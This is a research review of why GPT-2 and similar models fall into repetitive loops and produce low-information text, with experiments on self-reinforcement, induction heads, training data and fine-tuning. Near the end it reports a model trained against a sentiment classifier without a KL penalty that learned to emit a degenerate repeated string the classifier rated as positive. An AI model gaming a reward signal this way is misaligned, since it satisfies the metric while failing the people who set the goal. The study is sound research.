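Predictable text tends to rely on common words. Welleck and colleagues recorded the token their Transformer ranked most likely at each position in human text. These predictions included about 11,600 different tokens, compared with 18,900 in the text itself. The model had human text as its context at every step, so loops in its own output cannot explain the difference.

Part of the difference would appear even if the model's probabilities were perfect. A word with a 10% chance in each of ten places should occur about once, but it will never be the top choice if another word is more probable each time. The count therefore shows what is lost by always taking the top choice, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model's probabilities are wrong.

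The same model's continuations of test articles contained 10,800 different tokens with greedy decoding and 9,500 with beam search, compared with 19,800 in the human text. Loops account for some of this larger shortfall. Welleck and colleagues cite dialogue research that links a lack of rare words to readers finding text dull.

### Measures of thin content

Average surprisal can flag a single text as too predictable. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report from OpenAI, describes a simple detector that applies a threshold to the total probability of a text. Using GPT-2 XL to compute the probabilities, the detector recognised text generated by top-k sampling (k = 40) with 83% to 85% accuracy. This tested for machine authorship rather than lack of information. Predictable text, such as standard legal wording, can still matter to its reader. Average surprisal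 also cannot distinguish surprising information from gibberish.

**Rare-word counts** are easy to compute and interpret, but they depend on the text's subject and length, and they give nonsense a high score. In the continuation of the stranded-whales story that GPT-2 Large produced by plain sampling, one of the rarest words is the made-up word "umidauda".

**Named entities**, such as people, places and organisations, often mark a specific claim, as do dates and quantities. A program can count them but can't tell whether they make sense together. In the same whale story, for example, sea creatures are "swept into the sea by the Holden CS118 and Adelaide Airport CS300". Repetition can also raise the count, as it would in the beam-search sample that repeated the name of a Mexican university.

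**Human raters** can consider meaning when they judge how specific a text is, but they miss some signs that it says little. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) reports that readers don't notice when a text overuses probable words, although automatic detectors pick this up easily. The story ratings fit this finding, because top-k sampling scored as well as human writers despite using common words much more heavily.

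Raters' opinion of one quality can also affect how they score another. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), people gave varied sets of responses low scores for diversity when the responses were poor. The researchers therefore asked about quality first, then told raters to ignore it when judging diversity. Raters probably need to separate specificity from fluency in the same way, for instance by judging whether a continuation would fit a different prompt equally well.

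## Why a loop starts and why it continues

A loop starts when the model writes some span a second time, and it continues as the model keeps repeating that span. Researchers understand why loops continue much better than why they start. They have measured how the probability of a sentence rises as copies of it accumulate, and they have found parts of the network that do the copying. The first repeat has several rival explanations, and much of the evidence for them comes from models other than the released GPT-2.

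### Why repetition reinforces itself

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured self-reinforcement, the rise in a span's probability each time the text repeats it. They used a 750-million-parameter Transformer, about the size of GPT-2 Large. It had the same design as the model of Welleck and colleagues and was trained on the same Wikipedia text, Wikitext-103. Only about 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the sentence before them, so the model had almost no sentence loops to learn from.

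The researchers repeated a sentence such as "I love oranges." 100 times and fed the whole text to the model. They recorded the probability the model gave to each token in the text, without having it generate any, so they could compare the probability of "oranges" in the second or fiftieth copy with its probability in the first. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

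For all three sources, including the random strings, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. So did the share of tokens that were the most probable at their position, which are the ones greedy decoding would pick.

Sentences that were more probable at first also gained more probability when repeated. When Xu and colleagues split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the more probable groups reached higher probabilities. Greedy decoding favours probable tokens, so the sentences it produces are especially prone to this reinforcement.

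Small increases in each token's probability matter because a sentence contains many tokens. If the model is sampling and each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the chance of another complete copy is 12%. At 0.99 it is 82%, and at 0.999 it is 98%. Sampling can therefore leave a loop easily after a few repetitions, but only rarely after many. Greedy decoding continues the loop as long as every token in it remains the most probable choice.

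An earlier study by He and colleagues found that a language model could continue with good text even after a prompt made of its own repetitive sentences. Xu and colleagues argue that the apparent conflict with their findings arises because the earlier study used plain sampling. Once a random draw departs from the repeated sentence, the new text no longer matches the earlier copies, and the raised probabilities no longer apply.

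Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, ran a related test on GPT-2 itself. They apparently used the Small version, since their plots stop at layer 11. They gave it five sentences from a random article, followed by one to three copies of a test sentence. Then they compared GPT-2's continuation with the test sentence using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with identical texts scoring 1.

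| Copies in the prompt | Sentence from an earlier GPT-2 loop | First sentence of an article | Last sentence of an article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Repeating any of the three kinds of sentence made GPT-2 more likely to repeat it again, but from the first copy onward, it was much more likely to repeat sentences from its own loops than the other two kinds. Individual sentences varied widely around the averages. For the article sentences at three copies, the standard deviation was above 0.4, so GPT-2 repeated some almost word for word and others hardly at all.

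### Induction heads

The most likely mechanism for this copying is a kind of attention head. Each layer of a Transformer contains several attention heads. Each head gives every earlier position a weight and passes a weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the current one.

An **induction head** gives most of its attention weight to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In "the dog ran home and the dog", an induction head at the second "dog" attends to "ran" and raises its score as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that stores at each position the identity of the previous token, so the position of "ran" also stores "dog". The induction head attends to "ran" because this stored token matches the current one.

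Such a circuit would explain the main features of self-reinforcement. It matches earlier text without relying on grammar or meaning, so it works on random strings. Each copy of a sentence also adds another position that points to the same next token. Xu and colleagues measured only probabilities and left the cause inside the network to later work, so this link is an inference from separate studies.

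In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for induction heads in loops that models had generated themselves. They studied Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, all newer than GPT-2. They counted a head as an induction head if more than half of its attention went to the tokens due to come next in the loop, and found such heads in all three models. Other heads attended to earlier copies of the current token, which could help the model detect that it is repeating.

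A long loop is even harder to leave because GPT-2's input is limited to the most recent 1,024 tokens. A 20-token sentence fills that window after about 51 copies, and by then the original prompt has dropped out. Nothing left in the input suggests a different continuation.

### The training objective

Self-reinforcement begins only after something has repeated, so it can't fully explain the first repeat. Welleck and colleagues blame likelihood training, which never scores a passage the model has written. The training therefore doesn't prepare the model for greedy decoding or beam search, which use its predictions to search for a probable passage.

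Their best evidence is that further training with a different objective greatly reduced repetition in their Transformer while perplexity stayed almost the same. This shows that the new objective can prevent loops. It is weaker evidence that likelihood training causes them, because the new objective could reduce repetition without acting on its cause.

The likelihood training objective also can't be sufficient to cause loops, because the same model with the same weights loops or doesn't depending on the decoding method. Chiang and Chen gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of web pages like those it was trained on. About 93% of the continuations fell into a loop with greedy decoding, compared with fewer than 1% with each sampling method they tried.

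Likelihood training does not always produce a model that loops under greedy decoding. What the model can learn from its training text also matters. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) kept the likelihood objective but hid many earlier repeats from the model during training. Only 2.1% of the 4-grams in its greedy output were repeats, compared with 32.6% for the same design trained normally.

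### Words that many others lead to

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) traces loops to language itself, in which many different words make the same next word likely. For example, "of" often follows "one", "most", "because" and "instead". The paper defines a word's *inflow* as the sum of its probabilities after every word that can precede it. Text keeps returning to a high-inflow word, and each time it can continue with the same words as before.

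They develop the argument for a Markov chain, a simple model in which the next word depends only on the current one. Let B be a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that word j follows word i. The derivation then has four steps:

1. Multiplying B by itself k times gives a table, written B^k, of the probabilities of moving between words in k steps. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of returning to the starting word.
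2. If words have m possible successors on average, there are about m^k paths of k steps from each word. With a vocabulary of n words, about m^k ÷ n of those paths return to the start.
3. A repeat requires the chain to follow the same returning path twice, so the average probability of such a path has to be squared.
4. Adding up these squared probabilities for all the returning paths, averaging over the starting words and simplifying with an inequality gives a measure of repetition for loops of every length:

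R = sum over k of [trace(B^2k) ÷ m^k]

The trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. In greedy decoding every word has just one successor, so m is 1, the division no longer shrinks the terms, and R can become infinite. Inflow appears in an upper bound on R, which holds under certain conditions on B:

R ≤ (overall size of B²) ÷ (smallest value, over all words, of m − ½ × (outflow + inflow))

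Here, a word's inflow is its column total in B², and its outflow is its row total. A very large inflow makes the denominator small and the bound high.

A high upper bound allows a lot of repetition but doesn't show that repetition occurs. The Markov chain also lacks the effect that keeps loops going. In the Transformer that Xu and colleagues tested, each round of a loop made the next one more probable. In a Markov chain, each round has the same probability however many have come before. If the three steps of a loop have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, each round has a probability of 0.1, and three further rounds have a probability of 0.001. Xu and colleagues raise this objection too, pointing out that language models use a much longer context than one word.

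Fu and colleagues extend their result to general language models by assuming that the probabilities at each step differ from the Markov chain's by random amounts that average zero. In a loop, though, the differences all go in the same direction, because the probability of the repeated tokens keeps rising. Inflow may help explain where a text returns to, but not why it stays in the loop.

Li and colleagues tested the account by training the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on Wikitext-103. They used Fu and colleagues' remedy, which merges high-inflow word pairs into single tokens, and varied which pairs they merged.

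| High-inflow pairs merged | Share of training words | Repeated 4-grams in greedy output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 32.6% |
| All | 31.1% | 28.4% |
| Only pairs that recur within a passage | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| A random selection of the same size | 8.1% | 37.6% |

Merging only the recurring pairs worked as well as merging all pairs, while merging a random selection made the results worse. The benefit therefore seems to come from removing repeats in the training text. Even the best result still had far more repetition than human writing.

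### Exposure bias

**Exposure bias** is the idea that one early mistake leads a model to make more, because training always supplies human text as the context and so never shows the model a context containing its own mistakes. Chiang and Chen reasoned that if exposure bias causes loops, GPT-2 must make mistakes before a loop begins, and those mistakes must noticeably change its internal state.

To check for mistakes before the loop, the researchers compared 50 pairs of passages. Each pair contained a real continuation and GPT-2's greedy one, cut off before the looping span. They identified GPT-2's version in 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the passages included the first copy of the looping span, they identified it in 92%. The researchers judged the pairs themselves, but a separate test with RoBERTa-Large, a model that fills in missing words, supported this result. RoBERTa-Large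 assigned GPT-2's text a lower probability than the human text as soon as the prompt ended.

For the second condition, they counted how many hidden states from human text lay close to each hidden state from generated text. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that GPT-2 computes for each token. The count fell rapidly as the text went on with greedy decoding, but only slightly with sampling. It dropped below the level for human text about ten tokens before the repetition began.

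Chiang and Chen conclude that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. Their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because both would also hold if something else made the text bland and then repetitive.

Plain sampling causes almost no loops, which also counts against the general idea that loops start when the model's mistakes take it away from human writing. Sampling puts more improbable tokens into a text than greedy decoding does, so by that account it should cause more loops. A narrower account, in which only mistakes towards overly predictable text lead to loops, could still be right.

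Welleck and colleagues found that their Transformer favoured recently used words even when its entire context was human text, so the model's own mistakes cannot fully explain the repetition either.

### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues argue that models repeat because their training text does. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and scientific papers, and sorted the passages in each by the share of repeated word pairs. They then split each collection into six parts of equal word count and trained a new model with GPT-2's smallest architecture on each part. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. The output contained over ten times as much repetition as the training text.

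Sorting text by repetition also sorts it by kind. A highly repetitive part might contain more lists or sports results, for example, which could encourage loops for other reasons. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept the text the same. During training, they hid each repeated word pair from the model's attention heads with a probability of 60%. The model still had to predict every word, but it often could not look at earlier copies to do so. As a control, they hid the same number of tokens at random.

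| Training text | Normal training | Random tokens hidden | Repeats hidden | Human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikitext-103 | 32.6% | 22.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 42.2% | 27.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 67.9% | 52.3% | 11.1% | 0.6% |

The figures show the share of 4-grams that are repeated, and the models used greedy decoding. Hiding the repeats removed most of the excess, which suggests that the models loop because they have learned to copy from earlier in the text. But on web pages, the output still contained about 18 times as much repetition as human writing.

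Learning to copy helps a model predict human text. On Wikitext-103, hiding the repeats worsened perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26. Li and colleagues also examined 300 repeats there. About half were grammatical, such as recurring articles and prepositions, and roughly a quarter were words tied to the passage's topic. Hiding the earlier occurrence of a topic word from a normally trained model noticeably lowered the probability of its next occurrence, while hiding grammatical repeats made little difference.

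An article about a lobster keeps using the lobster's name, so a model predicts text better when it raises the probability of names it has already seen. It can then do the same for a whole sentence, which helps to explain how a model can produce sentence loops when its training text contains almost none.

Li and colleagues did not test the released GPT-2, which was trained on WebText. Their closest match to that data was OpenWebText2, which was modelled on WebText, but they used only a sample about as large as Wikitext-103. They also tested released models of several sizes from another family, OPT. Repetition fell as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but it fell little beyond that size, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

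### Neurons and features linked to repetition

If repetition is a learned skill, parts of the network should become active when a model uses it. Hiraoka and Inui looked for these parts among the neurons, the individual units in the layers between the attention heads. They studied the three models in which they had examined induction heads, plus a Japanese model. For each model, they collected 1,000 looping texts and compared every neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after the start of the repeated passage's second copy.

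A few neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the loop went on. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers. Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the second copy reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Most of the texts still looped, so these neurons are at most part of the cause.

Activating the neurons in normal text made loops more common. Activating random neurons did too, but had a smaller effect, so part of the increase may come from disturbing the model. In one case, Gemma finished its current sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention, as one would expect if the neurons trigger copying.

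*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Features are patterns of activity across many neurons. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts them so that each one ideally corresponds to a single recognisable property of the text.

To find the layers involved, the researchers used inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how strongly each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson". They then amplified the features in those layers one at a time. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if the resulting output scored at least 0.4 on a measure based on recurring single tokens. The table gives the average scores for layer 9 of GPT-2 Small when the researchers changed all of that layer's repetition features together.

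| Questions | Unchanged | Features amplified | Features suppressed | Other features amplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for lists | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Academic questions | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Simple factual questions | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The increase in repetition when the features were amplified is partly circular evidence, because the researchers had chosen the features for that effect. The decrease when the features were suppressed is better evidence that GPT-2 normally uses them, but it was large only for lists, where the original answers were most repetitive. Because the researchers suppressed them throughout each answer, the test does not separate the features' role in starting a loop from their role in continuing it.

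In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found traces of repetition in early layers as well. They mainly studied newer models that accept images, and mostly loops they had provoked on purpose.

### Different routes into the same loop

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) distinguishes loops that arise by themselves from loops that a prompt sets up. The study used three sizes of Pythia, a family of Transformers for research, with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. It did not include GPT-2.

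The 1.4-billion-parameter model received the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82% led to a loop under greedy decoding. For each loop, a second prompt contained only the looping text, written out twice. Both prompts produced the same output, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop started.

In the natural loops, the model's confidence was high from the first round. After the prompts that contained only copies, its confidence began low and rose sharply around the second round. Many attention heads each contributed a little to the natural loops, while a few heads produced most of the copying after the copies-only prompts. Two heads were active in both conditions, but in the natural loops they peaked only after the text contained two copies.

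This timing suggests that something other than ordinary copying starts a natural loop, and that the copying heads start contributing once there is something to copy. But the comparison has a weakness because the researchers selected the natural prompts for leading to loops, and the prompts included the model's own text up to the start of the loop. Both conditions make high confidence in the first round less surprising.

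The distinction was also much weaker in the smallest model, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. GPT-2 Small is closer in size to that model than to the 1.4-billion-parameter one, so it is unclear which pattern it would follow.

### A census of 17 models

If the training data determined how much a model repeats, models of similar size trained on the same text should repeat to a similar degree. Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested a version of this prediction in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*.

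The test uses an *argmax map*, which is greedy decoding with a two-token context. The program gives the model two random tokens, takes the most probable next token, drops the oldest token and repeats. The number of token pairs is finite, so every run eventually enters a cycle. The shortest cycle is a single token repeating, called a fixed point. Vera Zúñiga ran the map from 96 random starts on each of 17 models and recorded the share of runs that ended at a fixed point.

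Eight of the 17 models were "funnels", in which at least 30% of runs reached a fixed point and at least 30% ended at the same token. Seven of the models allowed a comparison at matched sizes, because all had learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text. These are the results for the smaller size:

| Model | Type of network | Runs ending at a fixed point | Runs ending at the commonest token |
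| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Transformer | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | Transformer | 5% | 46% |
| RWKV-4, 169 million | Recurrent | 0% | 47% |
| Mamba, 130 million | Recurrent | 0% | 57% |

Only Pythia was a funnel, although the models had nearly the same data and size. The type of network doesn't explain the difference either, since Pythia and GPT-Neo are both Transformers. Pythia and RWKV-4 had the same most common endpoint, the line break, but only Pythia stayed there. Both Transformer families kept their pattern at larger sizes, up to 1 billion parameters for Pythia and 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo.

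Pythia was still a funnel when trained on a copy of the Pile with most duplicate documents removed. This is only weak evidence against the training-data explanation, because the deduplicated copy was smaller and training repeated much of it.

The census also casts doubt on inflow as an explanation. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the most common endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one model. Its inflow was very high in 12 of the 13 models that allowed the check, but common words tend to have high inflow anyway.

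These results are weak evidence about loops in ordinary text. The map uses two tokens at a time, and when Vera Zúñiga increased this to 16, the fixed points disappeared in four of the six models tested. A nine-token prompt could also change a model's class. The measure counts only single-token cycles, so a model that repeated a whole sentence forever would score zero.

*Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (Zúñiga, 2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-2 Medium had no dominant fixed point, and 24 random starts led to 11 different endpoints. Yet Welleck and colleagues had found that about half of the 4-grams in the model's greedy continuations of Wikipedia articles were repeats.

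The census compared finished models that also differed in their tokenizers, training schedules and other details, so it can't overturn the experiments of Li and colleagues, who changed the training and measured the effect. It does show that data and size don't fully determine at least one kind of repetitive behaviour.

### Which accounts are compatible

The objective, training-data and induction-head accounts can all be true because they describe different stages of one process. Human text contains repeats that help to predict later words. Likelihood training rewards a model for using them, and the model develops attention heads that copy. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2026 study by Aoyama and Wilcox that supports this connection. It found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text governs whether induction heads form at all.

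Li and colleagues also argue that repeats in the training data are the common factor behind the other accounts and their remedies. One of their tests only partly supports this claim. A training method that discourages words already in the text cut repeated 4-grams from 32.6% to 4.4%. The figure was 6.9% when they applied the method only to words in repeated pairs, and 10.9% when they applied it to an equally large random selection of earlier words. Targeting the repeats helped, but the random selection produced most of the same improvement.

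Inflow is compatible with the other evidence as a minor influence on where a text returns to. It conflicts with that evidence if one treats the Markov chain as a full description of a language model, because repetition in a Markov chain does not make further repetition more likely. Exposure bias is also compatible if the harmful mistakes are the bland ones. Greedy decoding produces a predictable sentence, which is likely to recur, and the copying heads can then continue the repetition.

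Chiang and Chen measured self-reinforcement in the released GPT-2 model, and Yao and colleagues found features in GPT-2 Small that affect repetition. The evidence that natural loops begin without the copying heads comes only from Pythia, so how GPT-2 produces the first repeat is still unknown.

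## Comparing GPT-2 with a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to tokens, so it could remove the cause of loops or low-information text. Comparing the base model with a fine-tuned copy can test this, but it is easy to also change the decoding strategy, the output length or the task that each model is actually performing.

### How to make a fair comparison

The comparison should use the same prompts, output length, decoding strategy and decoding settings for both models. GPT-2 loops on most prompts with greedy decoding and on very few with sampling, so a difference in decoding can hide any effect of fine-tuning. Running the base model with greedy decoding and the fine-tuned model with top-p sampling would mostly measure the effect of the decoding strategy. Testing both models with greedy decoding and again with sampling is better still, since the models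 may differ under only one of the two strategies.

A single output from each model is weak evidence of which is better. Suppose two models each loop on half of all prompts. In one pair of outputs out of four, the first model will loop and the second won't, even though they loop equally often. Even with 100 prompts, each model's measured looping rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A comparison should therefore use many prompts, with the same number of outputs from each model for each prompt. Any printed examples should be chosen at random, unlike OpenAI's unicorn article, which was the best of ten attempts.

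Nguyen's Harry Potter experiment showed that repetition within a text and similarity between texts need separate measures. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) reports both distinct-n and Self-BLEU for fine-tuned copies of GPT-2.

### When the base model misses the task

Base GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so it may continue a request for a story with a second request or a reader's comment. If such a continuation contains little information, the reason may only be that the model did not produce a story at all.

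Duval, Lamson and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Writer's Block*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 313 novels to fill in a missing paragraph. The input contained the paragraphs on either side of the gap, a summary or keywords, the names to include, the genre and the length, each introduced by a special marker. The researchers also gave raw GPT-2 either the preceding paragraph alone or the complete input.

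On novels left out of fine-tuning, the fine-tuned copy used far more of the requested names and somewhat more of the keywords, and its paragraphs resembled the originals more closely. Raw GPT-2 made little use of the extra information even when it received all of it. The markers that introduced this information had played no part in GPT-2's original training, so the model had not learned to treat what followed them as instructions. The results show that fine-tuning helped the model use the extra information, but they don't show that raw GPT-2 writes emptier prose.

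The study measured how closely the generated text resembled the original paragraph, but the keywords came from that paragraph, so a model that reuses them will resemble it for that reason alone. One of the printed samples from the fine-tuned model opens with a 16-word sentence copied from the summary. The study also found the fine-tuned text slightly less fluent, but it measured fluency by the original GPT-2's perplexity, which favours GPT-2's own text. The study did not measure repetition.

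A base model can even get a better repetition score than a fine-tuned model when it has missed the task. In *Automatic Generation of German Drama Texts Using Fine Tuned GPT-2 Models* (Bangura, Barabashova and colleagues, 2023), several models continued 100 scenes from plays. The base model was a German GPT-2 with the same architecture as GPT-2 Small but different training text and weights.

| Measure | Base model | Fine-tuned on plays | Human plays |
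| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences per speech | 64.74 | 5.40 | 3.21 |
| Words per sentence | 4.60 | 6.89 | 8.82 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.503 | 0.433 | 0.576 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.921 |

The base model is closer to human writing on distinct-1 and distinct-2. But its speeches averaged 65 very short sentences, so it was hardly writing dialogue, and the researchers left it out of the rest of their analysis.

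One way to compare GPT-2 fairly with a fine-tuned model is to use prompts that a base model can continue without instructions, such as the first lines of a story. Another is to count off-task outputs separately and compare repetition only among the rest.

### GPT-2 and a specialised story model

*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See et al., 2019) compares two fine-tuned or purpose-built models using the same prompts, decoding and length. It uses WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas posted on Reddit and the stories users wrote in response.

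The first model was GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on about 192,000 of these pairs. The second was the Fusion Model, which has about twice as many parameters and was trained only on WritingPrompts. Its designers trained one network to write stories, froze it, and then trained a second network that had access to the first one's internal states. They intended this to make the stories more relevant to their prompts.

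See and colleagues generated one story from each model for each of 1,000 prompts, and repeated this for values of k in top-k sampling from 1 to the size of the whole vocabulary. Each generated story had exactly 150 words, and they cut the human stories to the same length.

The researchers first tested how well each model connects a story with its prompt. For 1,000 human-written stories, they computed the probability of the story after its true prompt and after nine others chosen at random. GPT-2 gave the story its highest probability after the true prompt in 80.16% of cases, compared with 39.8% for the Fusion Model and 10% by chance. GPT-2 was also slightly better at recognising the right order of events. When the researchers swapped neighbouring sentences, GPT-2 gave an altered version a higher probability than the original for 2.17% of stories, compared with 3.44% for the Fusion Model.

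This advantage did not extend to repetition. At k = 10, distinct-1 was 42.4% for the Fusion Model and 60.0% for the human stories. GPT-2 scored slightly higher than the Fusion Model at most values of k, but the difference was tiny compared with the effect of k. GPT-2 reached the human distinct-1 score only at k = 2,000.

The two models' stories at k = 10 show both results. In the prompt, the words "long live the queen" really extend the queen's life.

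| Model | Extract |
| --- | --- |
| Fusion Model | "I was always so excited. I was always so scared." |
| GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned | "It seems that this queen is the queen of England" |

GPT-2 stays on the subject of the queen, while the Fusion Model's extract never mentions one. But GPT-2's sentence contains almost no information, and the passage around it uses "finally" three times in two sentences. At k = 1,000, GPT-2's story about the same queen is more specific but less coherent. For example, a plane sits idle "at 3:26 PM on a Thursday night".

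At low values of k, both models also used more verbs and pronouns in their stories than human writers did, and fewer nouns and adjectives. The models' sentences were shorter and followed fewer grammatical patterns.

See and colleagues also measured concreteness, using ratings from 1 to 5 of how much a word refers to something people can perceive. Among nouns, "television" scores 4.83 and "idea" 1.61. Among verbs, "talk" scores 4.07 and "hope" 1.25. At low k, the nouns were more concrete than those in human stories, and the verbs were less concrete. In one GPT-2 story at k = 10, the nouns averaged 4.72 and the verbs 2.49. The story describes a man's coat, tie, hair and eyes, mostly with forms of "be" and "have", and very little happens. In a story at k = 1,000, the nouns averaged 3.79 and the verbs 3.16.

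A drawback of GPT-2's close attention to the prompt was copying. For k below 100, GPT-2 generally copied far more words and phrases from the prompt than human writers did, and it copied more than the Fusion Model at every k.

A text can also repeat words no more than human writing does and still be monotonous. GPT-2's stories reached the human level of variety in three-word sequences at k = 600. For sequences of three parts of speech, such as pronoun, verb and noun, they reached it only at k = 6,000.

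See and colleagues conclude that low-k decoding causes the repetition. The evidence for this is strong, because changing k changed the repetition while the weights stayed the same. They also conclude that more training data alone is unlikely to fix it. GPT-2 had learned from 45 times as much text as the Fusion Model and repeated itself almost as much. This conclusion is less certain, since the two models also differ in size, design and tokens.

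The study did not include base GPT-2, so it can't show what fine-tuning changed. It used only the smallest version of GPT-2, because OpenAI had not yet released the larger ones when the experiments began. It also had no human ratings. These matter most at high k, where the stories matched human writing on most of the measures but often made no sense.

*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reports human ratings for a larger version of GPT-2. Chiang and Lee fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on WritingPrompts and sampled 200 stories from it with p = 0.9. Three English teachers rated these stories and 200 human-written ones on a scale from 1 to 5.

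| Quality | GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | 3.56 | 3.76 |
| Sentences fit together | 3.19 | 4.29 |
| Enjoyable to read | 2.59 | 3.78 |
| Relevant to the prompt | 2.38 | 3.35 |

The teachers rated GPT-2's grammar nearly as high as that of the human stories, but rated it about a point lower on everything else. It scored low on relevance even though See and colleagues had found that the smallest GPT-2 responds strongly to its prompt. Reusing a prompt's words evidently doesn't make a story relevant to it. The teachers seldom agreed about individual stories, so the averages are more reliable than any single rating. This study also lacks a base model.

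### Loops after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning does not remove loops. In *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation*, Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories. They gave it five sentences and had it write five more with greedy decoding. In its output, 35.4% of consecutive sentences were exact repeats.

The task may have made repetition more likely, because the model had to continue past the point where a story in that collection ends. But training was not the only factor, since the share of repeats fell to 17.5% with the same weights when the researchers shifted the model's attention towards earlier sentences during generation.

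Fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 may also fail to stop generating text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text and gave it the first ten tokens of new passages. With greedy decoding, 37.91% of its outputs reached the 500-token limit, although the human passages were much shorter.

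Greedy decoding ends a text only if the end-of-text token is the most probable next token, and in a loop the most probable token is usually the one that continues the loop. Top-k and top-p sampling can also fail to end a text if the end-of-text token stays outside the set of permitted tokens. The researchers also built a version of GPT-2 in which the probability of ending rises at every step. All of its outputs stopped before the limit, but perplexity worsened from 20.92 to 27.25. The rising probability guarantees that the text ends, but the model can still loop before then.

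The 37.91% figure counts long outputs rather than loops, since a rambling text can reach the limit without repeating itself. In the German drama study, Bangura and colleagues read scenes from their fine-tuned models and found that they ended with words or phrases repeated in slightly altered form, even though the main system blocked any sequence of four tokens from appearing twice.

These results fit the idea that loops come from a learned tendency to copy. Ordinary fine-tuning still trains the model to maximize the likelihood of human text, and this objective rewards reusing earlier words. But none of the studies counted loops in base GPT-2 on the same prompts, so they don't show whether fine-tuning makes loops rarer or more common.

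### Fine-tuning on human preferences

Fine-tuning can also use people's judgements in place of example texts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Large in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). People saw four continuations of a text and chose the best. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any continuation. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make GPT-2 write continuations that score highly.

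The quantity that training maximised was

R = score − β × log(p_tuned ÷ p_original)

Here p_tuned and p_original are the probabilities of the continuation under the fine-tuned and original models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a continuation is 1,000 times more probable under the fine-tuned model than under the original, the penalty is about 6.9β. The penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to ordinary language.

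The researchers showed why the penalty is needed by training a model without it to write text that an automatic classifier would rate as positive. Given three prompts and sampled twice on each, the model produced the same string all six times: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a 99.97% chance of being positive. Here the training caused the repetition, both within each text and across prompts, and sampling could not prevent it.

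#### Positive and descriptive continuations

With the penalty in place, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to change GPT-2's style. One copy learned to write positive continuations and another to write vivid descriptions. For each of 1,024 book excerpts, the researchers showed three judges two continuations from the original GPT-2 and two from a fine-tuned copy, in random order. A majority of the judges preferred the fine-tuned copy for 88% of excerpts on the positive task and 86% on the descriptive one.

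Both models in this comparison were fine-tuned. The researchers had already fine-tuned the losing model on a collection of books, although OpenAI's summary of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), calls it the raw GPT-2. The continuations were also at most 24 tokens long, which is too short for most loops to develop.

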